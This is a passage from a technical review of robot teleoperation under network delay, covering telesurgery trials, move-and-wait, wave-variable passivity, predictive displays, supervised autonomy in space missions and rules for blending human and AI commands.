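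Delay has similar effects on driving a robot. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100. Drivers slowed down and strayed further from the route as the delay grew. Speed or accuracy first changed by a statistically significant amount when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. Electrical activity in the brain changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 ms, in a pattern that other research links to mental effort.

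The experiment found a significant change between 200 and 300 ms, but shorter delays may also do harm, because a test with ten people can easily miss a small effect. The researchers found no significant difference between 400 and 500 ms, and suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay. That limit seems too generous, because drivers were slower and less accurate at 400 ms than at 200 ms.

Slowing down probably kept the decline gradual. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a fixed program instead of a person tried to keep a simulated vehicle in its lane over 180 runs. The program was reliable with up to 150 ms of delay in the camera picture, but by 225 ms it mostly failed. Adding delay to its steering commands made it unstable sooner. The exact limits apply only to that program and road, but an operator who did not slow down might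 lose control in a similarly abrupt way.

### Jitter, lost data and bandwidth

A link with a short average delay can still be hard to use if the delay varies from one packet of data to the next. This variation is called jitter. An operator can learn to stop early when the delay is always 200 ms, but not when it jumps between 100 and 300 ms. The robot can even out the timing of commands by holding them in a short queue, which replaces the jitter with extra delay. The eye-surgery robot in Xu, Lian and colleagues (2025), *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery*, sets the length of its queue to the recent average delay plus twice the jitter. If commands took 40 ms on average with 10 ms of jitter, the queue would be 60 ms long.

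Packet loss means some data never arrives. The sender can resend a lost command, but later commands may have to wait for it. Lost video data can freeze or distort the picture. In the simulated trials in *TEAR* (2026), longer delay mainly made successful attempts slower, while severe packet loss caused more attempts to fail.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, tested these faults separately on a physical robot. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students steered a guidewire through a transparent model of blood vessels, making 480 attempts under 15 network conditions. On a good regional link, with 15 ms of delay each way, they succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts and took 63.5 seconds on average. On a link resembling a satellite connection, with 250 ms of delay each way, more jitter, 1 per cent packet loss and half the bandwidth, success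 fell to 78.1 per cent and the average time rose to 94.3 seconds. Each condition had only 32 attempts, so the difference in success rates is between 30 and 25 successes and could be due to chance.

When the researchers raised packet loss to 5 per cent on the good link, 87.5 per cent of attempts still succeeded, but all eight clinicians rated the condition unacceptable. Their ratings closely followed how good the video looked to them. The researchers had set the video to use 30 megabits per second, and when they cut the link to 25 in a preliminary test, the picture froze and the operators couldn't finish the task. The researchers left that condition out of the main experiment.

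### Telesurgery over short and long delays

Surgery provides the best evidence from real work, including a randomised trial. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals who needed an operation to remove the prostate or part of a kidney. Half were randomly assigned to a surgeon in another city and half to a surgeon in the same hospital, and all the surgeons operated with a robot. The trial tested whether the success rate of remote surgery was no more than 10 percentage points below that of local surgery. An operation counted as a success if the team followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to large blood vessels or nearby organs, didn't switch to another method and didn't postpone the operation because of a fault.

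The paper reports that surgery succeeded for all 36 patients in the remote group and 34 of 36 in the local group. After adjusting for differences between surgeons, the researchers estimated that the success rate was 2 percentage points higher with remote surgery. Under their statistical model, there was a 95 per cent probability that the true difference lay between 3 points lower and 15 points higher (the 95 per cent credible interval). Remote surgery therefore met the trial's standard.

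Nine patients had withdrawn, however, and the researchers estimated their results statistically. Surgeons actually performed 32 remote operations, all successful. The only observed failure was in the local group, where a crushed cable postponed an operation by three days. Thirty-two successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent. The surgical teams also judged success themselves, knowing which patients had had remote surgery.

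The delays were very short, with a mean network round-trip time that ranged from 20.1 ms over 1,000 km to 47.5 ms over 2,800 km on dedicated lines. On average, the video lost no more than 1.5 frames per operation. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown for the same model of robot in 18 earlier operations, all successful. The network round trip averaged 38.4 ms, compressing and decompressing the video took 20.0 ms, and displaying it took 21.4 ms. If those intervals don't overlap, they add up to about 80 ms, not counting the time the robot's arms took to move. So the trial supports remote surgery over a fast and steady link, but it can't show whether a delay of 200 or 300 ms would be safe.

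The operations in Kuwait came closer to those delays. In the first, the network round-trip time averaged 181 ms and briefly exceeded 300 ms. Aldousari and colleagues report that these peaks lasted a second or two and that nobody noticed them. A local surgeon was ready to take over if the delay stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes, which never happened. All five patients recovered without complications, but with only five patients and no comparison group, we can't tell how much risk the delay added.

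Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, a letter to a medical journal, argue that claims for remote surgery go beyond the evidence. They conclude from earlier simulator and animal studies that delays under 200 ms are ideal, delays of 200 to 320 ms may be manageable with a well-designed system, and longer delays are clinically doubtful. They also warn that many places lack networks good enough to keep delays this short. The letter contains no new experiments, and the randomised trial doesn't contradict it, since every average network delay in the trial was under 50 ms. Their caution seems right for anyone who would use that trial to justify surgery over an ordinary or very long connection.

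Xu and colleagues accepted a much longer delay for their eye-surgery robot. The loop delay averaged 429 ms and hardly depended on distance. It was 422 ms when the surgeon was 3 km away and 439 ms at 600 km. The arm itself responded in about 44 ms. The researchers considered the total delay acceptable because a 2008 study had put the limit at 600 ms.

Surgeons injected fluid under the retina in 51 rabbits, and succeeded at the first attempt in 26 of 27 remote operations but in only 13 of 24 done by hand. The remote surgeons used a robot that filtered out tremor and could scale their movements down to one-thirtieth. The comparison therefore shows that the robot's steadiness outweighed the harm from the delay, but not how large that harm was. In ten more rabbits, surgeons used the same robot on site and succeeded at the first attempt every time, so the steadiness probably explains most of the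 improvement.

Shrinking the movements also makes the delay less dangerous. If a surgeon's hand moves at 30 mm per second, an unscaled instrument travels about 13 mm during a 429 ms delay. At one-thirtieth scale, it travels 0.43 mm. That is still more than the thickness of a rabbit's retina, so the surgeon must also move slowly near the retina. Using the same robot, surgeons removed a short piece of thread from a flat part of the retina at the first attempt in seven of ten pig eyes. Removing it from a fold in the retina was harder, and they succeeded at the first attempt in only one of five. No surgeon tried the harder task by hand or without the delay, so the delay may not be the reason for the worse results.

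### Why the limits disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different intervals. Asif and colleagues define latency as the time from the surgeon's command to the robot's action. By that definition, the eye-surgery system might be well under their 200 ms, although its surgeons waited 429 ms to see the result. The 164 ms in Kuwait covers only the network. The joystick and reaching experiments report only the delay that the researchers added to the equipment's own.

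The task matters at least as much. A small target needs more corrections, and each one takes time. A fast movement carries the hand further before the operator sees it. Chen, Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which operators guided a wire towards the heart with up to 1,000 ms of added delay. Their completion times didn't change significantly, even though they noticed delays of 400 ms or more. A ping-pong player using *ExtremControl* would fail at a much shorter delay.

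Operators also differ in experience. Each surgeon in the randomised trial had performed more than 500 robotic operations, while the joystick drivers were volunteers with a mean age of 23 who had practised only without delay. Someone who has worked with a steady delay for weeks may do better than either group's results suggest, but most of these experiments are too short to test this.

*Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) reports that even one operator's sensitivity to delay can vary with the direction of the movement, the layout of the workspace, and whether the robot is real or simulated. The kitchen operator might hardly notice a 300 ms delay while the robot carries the glass slowly across an open floor, but the same delay might make them knock over another glass when they fit this one into the rack.

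## Ways of working despite delay

### Move and wait

When the delay reaches a second or more, most people stop steering continuously. They make a short movement, hold still until the picture catches up, and make the next one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy without prompting. It made their work so regular that he could use data collected without delay to predict how long a delayed task would take.

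Ferrell's manipulator could only slide in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work at MIT with an arm that had six degrees of freedom. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, watching on a television. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running the tape from a recorder to a second machine that played it back. All three students used move-and-wait without having been told about it.

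Each wait added slightly more than the delay itself, since the operator also needs a moment to react to the new picture. So, roughly,

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

Suppose the kitchen operator can put the glass in the rack in 6 seconds without delay, and reacts in 0.2 seconds.

| Number of waits | Time with 0.5 s delay | Time with 3.5 s delay |
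|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 s | 13.4 s |
| 8 | 11.6 s | 35.6 s |
| 15 | 16.5 s | 61.5 s |

With fifteen waits at the longer delay, the task takes about ten times as long as without delay. Black measured roughly the same factor, though he noted that it would change with the delay. He also stopped and repeated any trial in which a student made a serious error, so his times cover only successful attempts.

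The number of waits depends mainly on how precise the task is. In the plate task, a smaller hole made little difference without delay but clearly slowed the students when there was one. Without delay, they could jiggle an object around its target until it looked right, but with a 3.5-second delay they had to wait again after each jiggle.

The students also had trouble holding still while they waited. Their hands drifted, and breathing alone could spoil a precise alignment, so Black recommended a brake to lock the controls during each wait. He had switched off force feedback, and the students sometimes pressed the gripper hard into the table without noticing. The gripper then couldn't slide sideways, and they could need several waits to find out why.

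Moving and waiting also works only when the surroundings stay still. An operator can use it to handle a glass standing on a table, but not one that is rolling, because the glass keeps moving during the wait.

### Why delayed force feedback can make a robot shake

With force feedback, Black's students would have felt the gripper pressing on the table. But late forces are a problem because a motorised controller pushes the operator's hand immediately, whereas the operator can ignore a late picture until it is up to date.

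Suppose the robot's hand touches the dishwasher door. The contact force reaches the operator's controller late and pushes the operator's hand back. The robot copies this movement late and loses contact with the door. When the force on the controller disappears, the operator's hand springs forward, and the robot hits the door again. If each blow is harder than the last, the robot shakes.

Engineers describe this timing as phase. A repeating movement passes through 360 degrees in each cycle, so a delay of T seconds sets back a movement of f cycles per second by

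phase lag = 360° × f × T

Feedback normally opposes the movement that caused it. With an extra lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle, it pushes the same way as the movement instead. A loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can take before it becomes unstable, measured at the frequency where a disturbance comes back round the loop the same size as it set out. If the margin is 60 degrees at 1 cycle per second, the loop can tolerate

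T = 60° ÷ (360° × 1 per second) = 0.167 seconds

of added delay, or about 167 ms, counting both directions. At 3 cycles per second, the same margin allows only 56 ms. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* draws the general conclusion that delay limits the bandwidth of the loop, which means how rapid a movement it can follow.

Delay is more likely to make a robot unstable when it touches something hard. When the robot presses on a steel sink, a tiny movement produces a large force, which usually raises the frequency at which the stability margin is measured. The same robot may be steady while it holds a sponge.

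### Keeping the link from creating energy

To calculate a phase margin, a designer needs a model of everything in the loop, including the operator's arm and whatever the robot is touching. Nobody can supply such a model for an ordinary kitchen. A different approach uses passivity. A passive system, such as a spring or a stack of plates, can't give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has received since.

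Niemeyer and colleagues explain why this helps. Passive parts joined together make a passive whole, and a feedback loop of passive parts is stable. People also seem to interact stably with any passive device. If the robot, its controllers and the link are all passive, the designer doesn't need to know whether the robot will touch something soft or hard.

An ordinary delayed link isn't passive. Suppose signals take 0.1 seconds each way and the robot's fingers already rest against the door. The operator moves forward at 0.1 metres per second for 0.2 seconds, then stops. The robot copies the movement against a resistance of 20 newtons and does

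20 N × 0.02 m = 0.4 joules

of work. But the resistance reaches the operator just as their hand stops, so the operator has done no work at all. The robot's motors have supplied 0.4 joules that nobody put into the link. If the late force now pushes the operator's hand back, the link gives out still more. This surplus energy feeds the shaking.

One remedy is to add damping, a drag that grows with speed, at both ends. For a link that couples the two hands like a spring, Niemeyer and colleagues give the condition

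damping > stiffness × half the round-trip delay

With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a round trip of 800 ms, the damping must exceed 200 newton-seconds per metre. Moving a hand at 0.1 metres per second would then take 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water.

Anderson and Spong found a more elegant remedy in 1989, using a theory developed for electrical networks. Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, then introduced wave variables, which put the idea in mechanical terms. Each end of the link sends a mixture of velocity and force instead of sending either one alone:

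u = (b × velocity + force) ÷ √(2b)

v = (b × velocity − force) ÷ √(2b)

The wave u travels to the robot and v travels back to the operator. The designer chooses the constant b, called the wave impedance. Squaring both expressions and subtracting gives

½u² − ½v² = velocity × force

The right-hand side is the power flowing towards the robot. So ½u² is the power going out, ½v² is the power coming back, and neither can be negative.

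All the link does is deliver each wave later. Any wave that comes out went in earlier, with the same energy. At every moment, therefore,

energy put in − energy taken out = energy of the waves still in transit

and since the energy in transit can't be negative, the link never gives out more than it has received, however long the delay. This argument assumes that the delay is constant. If it grows while a wave is arriving, the wave lasts longer at the far end and carries more energy than it started with. A link with jitter needs a queue that evens out the delay, or some further check on energy.

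The drawback is a duller sense of touch. In the door example, no wave has come back yet when the operator starts to move, so v is zero and the force on the operator's hand equals b times its velocity. If b is 20 newton-seconds per metre, the operator immediately feels a drag of 2 newtons. Over 2 cm, the operator puts in 0.04 joules, so the robot can do at most that much work on the door, a tenth of what it did before.

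A larger b passes on stronger contact forces but makes free movement feel heavier. A smaller b lets the hand move easily, but the operator may barely feel the glass. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that the operator would ideally lower b in open space and raise it just before contact. They also warn that making every part passive often produces more damping than stability requires.

Other controllers track energy and intervene only when more would come out of the system than had gone in. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* (2022), written by three DLR and ESA researchers, explains the version used in their 2019 Analog-1 experiment. From the International Space Station, the astronaut Luca Parmitano used a rover's arm to collect rocks in an aircraft hangar in the Netherlands. Each velocity command was sent with a measurement of the energy he had put in, and the robot slowed down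 whenever it would otherwise have delivered more. The system applied the same rule in the other direction by weakening the force on his hand.

Parmitano completed all his assigned sampling tasks and felt forces along and around all three axes. According to DLR (2019), the delay varied and averaged 800 ms, far longer than the loop in the 167 ms example could tolerate. However, this result comes from only one astronaut in one experiment. DLR also reports that the robot applied no force to its surroundings until the astronaut had sensed the contact, so every firm push came after the delay.

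### Predictive displays

Passivity can keep the robot steady, but the operator still sees delayed video. A predictive display adds a simulated robot that responds immediately. The NASA paper *Review of Teleoperator Research* describes one in which a computer draws the arm as a line figure over the video, and the operator's commands go to the drawing and the distant robot at the same time. With a delay of 800 ms, the kitchen operator would see the drawn hand reach the glass while the filmed hand was still on its way. They could stop the drawn hand in the right place without guessing how far the robot was ahead of the video.

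ROTEX, the Space Shuttle arm, used a much fuller simulation that included the arm's sensors and surroundings. Niemeyer and colleagues describe two parallel control loops, one through the real arm and one through the simulation, which had no signal delay. Data from the real arm updated the model of the scene. Such a simulation can also send forces to a hand controller immediately, which avoids the delayed force loop.

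The prediction is only as accurate as the model behind it. The computer usually has an accurate model of the arm, because the arm's links don't change length and the same commands drive the real and simulated arms. Its model of the kitchen is less reliable. Suppose someone has nudged the glass 3 cm since the robot last measured its position. In the simulation, the fingers close around the glass, and the operator may feel the grip through the controller. The real fingers hit the rim and tip the glass over, but the operator doesn't find out until 800 ms later.

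A line drawing of the arm alone still has the problem. If the real arm hits a half-open drawer, the drawn arm keeps moving through it.

Operators can guard against such errors by pausing near objects to compare the prediction with the delayed video, but they then have to move and wait again, though less often. A predictive display should therefore help most when the robot's hand crosses open space and least during final positioning, where delay added the most time for Black's students.

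### From movements to goals

Operators also wait less when each command covers more of the task. If the operator selects the glass and commands a grasp, the robot can use its own cameras and sensors to make all the small corrections, without sending anything over the network for each one. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, waiting once instead of eight times saves 24.5 seconds.

Under supervisory control, the robot does part of the work itself, and the designer decides how much. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews thirty years of research and describes a range of options, starting with a robot that switches to its own compliant control when it touches something. Mars rovers do much more on their own. Signals take minutes to reach them, so people on Earth choose where a rover should go and the rover steers itself there.

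An operator who leaves corrections to the robot also gives up some choices. In the SUPVIS Justin experiments of 2017 and 2018, astronauts on the space station gave tasks to a humanoid robot in Germany. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* (2019) describes how the astronauts planned the mission while the robot planned its own movements. Robohub reports that the astronauts sometimes found this limiting and wished for more immersive control. Parmitano, who had immersive control in Analog-1, asked whether the robot could do more by itself.

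The researchers responded with "scalable autonomy", which lets the operator choose how much to delegate. In their 2022 test on Mount Etna, the former astronaut Thomas Reiter often used a command that made the robot detect and collect a rock automatically. He was less keen on placing map markers for the robot to drive to, which seemed to take more effort than steering with a joystick. Delegating a task saves the operator work only if giving and checking the command takes less effort than controlling the robot directly.

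### Surface Avatar

Surface Avatar, run by DLR and ESA from 2022 to 2025, offered that choice to astronauts on the space station. The robots worked in an imitation Martian landscape at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich. Signals passed through relay satellites, which caused a round-trip delay of about 800 ms, and the bandwidth was 4 megabits per second in each direction (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025, *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin*).

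An astronaut could control Justin, a humanoid robot on wheels, in two ways. Under direct control, the astronaut moved its base or head with a joystick and its arm with a force-feedback device. Under task-level control, the astronaut selected an object in the robot's camera picture, and the screen listed the actions Justin could perform on it. Blue outlines showed the software's estimated position for each known object. If an outline appeared beside a rock, the astronaut could see that the estimate was wrong before ordering a grasp.

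In July 2023 Frank Rubio commanded three robots and finished all his tasks within the two hours available, according to DLR (2023). Using the robot Justin, he unloaded a lander and installed a seismic sensor.

The sessions with Bert, a small four-legged robot, show more clearly where the time went. Bert had an arm on its back with a magnet at the end. *Toward Space Exploration on Legs* (Seidel, Schmidt and colleagues) describes how two astronauts used it in July 2024 to find loose screws and pick one up. Each had 25 minutes. Finding the place and walking there took around 10 minutes, and picking up a single screw by joystick took the other 15. Both astronauts then chose a preset command that made the arm drop the screw into a bin on Bert's back.

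The delay was only one cause of those 15 minutes. The video had a low frame rate and showed no depth, and a laser pointer meant to help with aiming was slightly off. One astronaut also mixed up the joystick's directions at times. But the contrast with stowing makes sense, because the bin is fixed to the robot and a stored movement will always reach it, whereas a screw may lie anywhere on the ground.

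By the last session, in July 2025, the robot dog Spot could cope with that kind of uncertainty. ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* describes how Jonny Kim sent Spot to find and fetch sample containers. Spot missed one, detected the failure, and succeeded on a second attempt without Kim's help. Kim combined direct control with preset commands to make Justin move each container to the lander. The team also simulated damage to one of Bert's legs, and Kim had to retrain it to walk before it could enter a cave.

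The astronauts completed the tasks in all of these sessions, which is good evidence that people can direct capable robots despite an 800 ms delay. The sessions don't show how much time the higher-level commands saved, because no group of astronauts repeated the same task at each level. Also, only a handful of astronauts took part, and they worked with objects that the engineers had prepared and could message ground control with questions.

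### HomeBody and the loose request

A Surface Avatar command referred to a particular object and an action engineers had programmed, so it left little room for misunderstanding. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) replaced the list of commands with ordinary English. The Stanford system connects GPT Astra, a general vision-language model, to a Unitree G1 humanoid. This kind of model takes in images and text but, unlike a VLA, doesn't output the robot's movements.

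The researchers first told the robot to explore a kitchen it had never been in. Astra chose where to look from, while the robot collected pictures and laser scans. Astra used these to build a simulated copy of the room. When a request arrived, Astra picked a skill, such as walking, grasping, placing or opening a drawer, and a target for it. The robot carried out the skill and returned the result, and Astra chose the next step. The system needed no training in that kitchen.

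In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to gather the coffee bags "in the middle" and throw away the milk and juice cartons "that have gone bad". In another, the person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, and Astra located the drawer from stored pictures.

In these demonstrations, the software chooses the robot's route, its grasps and which hand opens the drawer. Surface Avatar had already delegated many decisions like these. But the software also makes decisions that determine the goal itself. When the person asks for bad cartons to be removed, it decides which ones count as spoiled. It also decides where "the middle" is, which object is the medicine, and when the kitchen is tidy.

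This can go wrong in several ways. Milk may still be fine a day past its printed date, or may sour before then because someone left it out overnight. A camera can read the date if that side of the carton is visible, but it can't smell the milk. "The middle" might mean the kitchen island or the middle of the table. A misplaced coffee bag is a small nuisance, but two people's medicines may share a drawer, and someone who takes the wrong one may come to harm.

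HomeBody's error correction only addresses failed movements. The robot retries when a grasp fails or it misses a drawer handle, because its cameras can detect that the movement didn't work. It wouldn't retry after dropping a good carton of milk into the bin, because every skill would have succeeded.

The robot's map can also go out of date, just as a predictive display's model can. If someone moves the medicine after the robot has explored the room, the robot will go to the wrong drawer. The mistake would be obvious if that drawer were empty, but it might go unnoticed if the drawer held a different bottle.

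The two demonstrations show that a general model can direct a humanoid through a long household task, but not how often it would succeed. *HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for a similar approach on the same type of robot. A vision-language model trained on five basic tasks completed 51 per cent of attempts on one set of new tasks and 42.5 per cent on another. With five examples of each task, success on the first set rose to 95 per cent.

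However, carrying out a task and understanding a request are separate abilities. The simulated agent in *HumanCLAW* (2026) receives a single instruction, such as to find a sofa and sit on it, and must work out every movement. Nearly everyone would agree on whether it had succeeded, but two people in the same household might disagree on whether a robot had handled the milk correctly.

The robot could ask the operator for help when it needs it. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner for a household robot that chooses one action at a time. With each action, it also states whether it needs human input and, if so, what to ask. Before throwing out a carton, such a robot could send the distant operator a photograph of the date and ask whether to keep it. Even over a link with several seconds of delay, this would take little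 longer than one wait plus the operator's time to answer. But the planner itself decides whether to ask, and if it is confident that a good carton is bad, it has no reason to ask.

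## How human and AI commands are mixed at the same moment

An operator who shares control of the robot's hand with the AI can intervene without waiting for a prompt from the software. If the hand heads for the wrong glass, the operator can steer it the other way while the AI is still moving it. The arbitration rule determines how the hand responds to the two conflicting commands.

### The basic rule and how it fails

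Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, put the rule in a form that much later work has used:

executed action = α × AI action + (1 − α) × human action

Blending takes a weighted average of the operator's and the AI's commands, where α is the AI's share of control, from 0 (direct teleoperation) to 1 (the AI alone). Suppose the operator's command moves a glass forward but drifts 4 cm per second to the left, while the AI's command moves it straight ahead. With α at 0.5, the drift falls to 2 cm per second. Blending corrects an unsteady hand well, but in this case it also halves any sideways movement the operator makes on purpose.

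Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older forms of assistance follow the same rule with different values of α, the AI's share of the command. For example, a robot that completes a grasp by itself once its hand is close enough keeps α at 0 until that point, then switches it to 1.

Suppose a bottle stands between the glass and the dishwasher. The operator steers left of it, at 10 cm per second forward and 10 to the left. The AI steers right of it, at 10 forward and 10 to the right. With α at 0.5, the sideways movements cancel and the robot carries the glass straight into the bottle. Either command alone would have avoided the bottle. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that this happens because the system combines two separate decisions without evaluating the resulting action.

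Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending can't trap the robot permanently unless the AI always pushes directly against the operator and α has exactly the value that makes the two commands cancel. If the AI's command is k times as large as the operator's, that value is 1 ÷ (k + 1), or 0.5 when they are equally large. The proof doesn't cover collisions, so it doesn't help with the bottle.

### Inferring the goal

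The AI can help only if its movement leads to something the operator is trying to reach. The simplest guess is the object nearest the robot's hand, but this ignores where the hand came from. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also tested a guess based on how far the operator has gone out of their way. If path length is the cost, then

probability of a goal ∝ e^(−detour) × its probability beforehand

where the detour is the distance travelled so far, plus the distance left, minus the direct distance from the start. Suppose the hand has moved 20 cm. The mug is now 25 cm away and was 30 cm from the start, a detour of 15 cm. The glass is 30 cm away and was 48 cm from the start, a detour of 2 cm. If we measure detours in units of 10 cm and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the glass now has a probability of about 79 per cent, although the mug is nearer.

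Many systems wait until one goal is clearly the most likely and only then start to help. Javdani and colleagues instead keep a probability for every goal, which they call a belief, and update it by Bayes' rule with each joystick command:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that someone with this goal would give this command

The robot then chooses the movement that leaves the lowest average cost, with each goal weighted by its probability. If the glass and the mug stand side by side 30 cm ahead, moving forward helps with both, so the robot moves forward even when both goals are equally likely. If the hand is midway between them, no movement helps with both, and the robot leaves the choice to the operator.

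The robot has to update its estimate of the operator's goal using only the operator's commands, not its own contribution to the movement. Otherwise, its help towards the glass would count as evidence that the operator wanted the glass, and would reinforce its first guess even if that guess was wrong.

The researchers tested this on people who used a joystick to steer a fork to a bite of food. A system that waited for a confident guess helped only 31 per cent of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach the required confidence. The new method turned the fork and moved it towards all the bites from the start. People finished sooner and used the joystick less with the new method, and they preferred it. In a simpler grasping task they were also faster, but showed no clear preference. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had already reported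 mixed opinions, with users weighing speed against keeping control.

The method assumes that the person has one fixed goal and acts as if the robot weren't helping. Real operators may change their minds or let the robot's movement influence them.

### When the guess is wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa measured the effect of a wrong guess with eight students, who moved a robot arm by moving their own. Each trial had two objects, and the researchers always asked for the farther one. In half the tasks, they told the AI the right answer. In the other half, the AI chose the nearer object, so it was wrong until the student had moved far enough to change its guess.

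The researchers compared two ways of setting α. "Timid" help grew with the AI's confidence but never took over completely. "Aggressive" help took full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Tasks lasted about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added 30.1 seconds. Aggressive help was faster for every student when the task was hard and the AI guessed right, but much slower than timid help when the AI guessed wrong. The researchers estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the AI is wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases. That figure is rough because the study had only eight people and two objects.

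Students usually noticed a wrong guess and pushed against it, which lowered the AI's confidence and gave control back to them. Some students didn't realise that aggressive help had taken over, because the robot was moving as they intended. An operator who doesn't notice the takeover may be slow to react when a later guess is wrong.

More recent systems infer the goal from pictures. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on 5,500 recorded robot episodes to identify the current action, such as picking up an apple, and its purpose, such as putting the apple on a plate. The operator begins the task by hand, approves the inferred purpose if it is right, and lets a vision-language-action model (VLA) finish. The operator and the AI take turns controlling the robot, but the approval step would also suit systems that blend their commands, since it shows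 the operator what the software has inferred before it acts.

The model's guesses about the purpose scored 0.821 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The general model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.554. In five tasks on a real robot arm, operators spent 39.8 per cent less time steering with the model than with Luna. The model still makes mistakes and has no reliable measure of its confidence, so it can't flag the guesses that the operator should check most carefully.

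People also steer differently, so a guess that works for one operator may be wrong for another. In *Adaptor*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) imitate these differences by adding random variations to recorded movements during training. They report that success then varied little between operators of different skill.

### SAPS: three rules for the same arm

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, do without goal inference. They take the finished output of π0.5, a pretrained VLA, and mix it with commands from a gamepad. Six numbers in each command describe how the robot's hand should move and turn. If the operator isn't touching the controls, α is 1. If they are, one of three rules applies:

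- Takeover sets α to 0, so the operator has full control.
- Equal blending sets α to 0.5.
- The cosine rule sets α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

| Angle between the commands | cos θ | AI's share, α |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (full agreement) | 1 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.953 |
| 90° (right angles) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.047 |
| 180° (direct opposition) | −1 | 0.002 |

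The cosine rule gives the AI nearly all the control when it and the operator agree, and the operator nearly all of it when they strongly disagree. Partial disagreement can cause a collision. Suppose the operator steers left round the bottle and the AI steers right at the same speed. If each steers 60 degrees from straight ahead, their commands are 120 degrees apart and the robot goes left with the operator. If each steers 30 degrees, the commands are 60 degrees apart and the robot goes right with the AI. At 45 degrees each, α is 0.5 and the robot hits the bottle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both blending rules can cause such collisions. Under the cosine rule, the operator can get the robot clear by pushing directly against the AI's command, which makes the robot back up.

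The gripper needs its own rule, because averaging "open" and "close" commands could make it drop a glass. The operator can open or close it at any time. On the real arm, the operator's choice holds for five seconds before the AI can change it.

Fourteen people tried all three rules and plain teleoperation in simulation, where they put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The participants didn't know which rule was active. Workload is the NASA-TLX score, where lower is better.

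| Control | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Cosine rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules beat teleoperation, and people had to steer for less than half the time. In simulation, equal blending did no better than teleoperation and felt slightly more demanding. The researchers think this is because one task required people to make a long movement in the direction opposite to the AI's. When α is 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel out, which is the exception in Dragan and Srinivasa's proof. The simplest rule, takeover, had the highest success rate on the real arm. But the researchers compared each rule's success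 rate only with those of teleoperation and the AI alone, so we can't say that takeover is better than the other two rules.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the tasks. These lay outside the AI's training, which is why the AI alone succeeded so rarely. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark closer to its training, the AI alone completed 91.3 per cent of the steps it attempted, and an expert operator using the cosine rule raised this only to 94.9 per cent.

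Time limits also made teleoperation look worse. On CALVIN, tripling the limit raised teleoperation's success rate from 47.4 to 86.8 per cent. On the real arm, people had 50 seconds per attempt and successful teleoperated attempts averaged 42.4 seconds, so many failures probably happened because people ran out of time. In a separate test, an expert teleoperating the arm from the same room succeeded every time.

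Finally, commands took only about 15 ms to get from the controller to the real arm. Over a slow link, the robot would mix the AI's current command with the operator's response to an old picture. Suppose the AI drifts left and the operator pushes right to correct it. If the AI has already turned right by the time the correction arrives, the cosine rule registers agreement and gives the AI control. *SAPS* didn't test this. *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) called the lack of knowledge about how shared control degrades with delay a significant barrier to its use, and these results don't remove it. (A system can also change α when the connection deteriorates.)

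### Assistron: the operator's command as evidence

*SAPS* mixes the commands after the AI has chosen its movement. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator's command influence that choice. It also uses π0.5 without retraining it. The operator gives a spoken instruction and the AI carries out the long movements. The researchers had noticed that the AI usually approaches the right object but fails at the moment of contact, so the system prompts the operator to help just before the gripper opens or closes.

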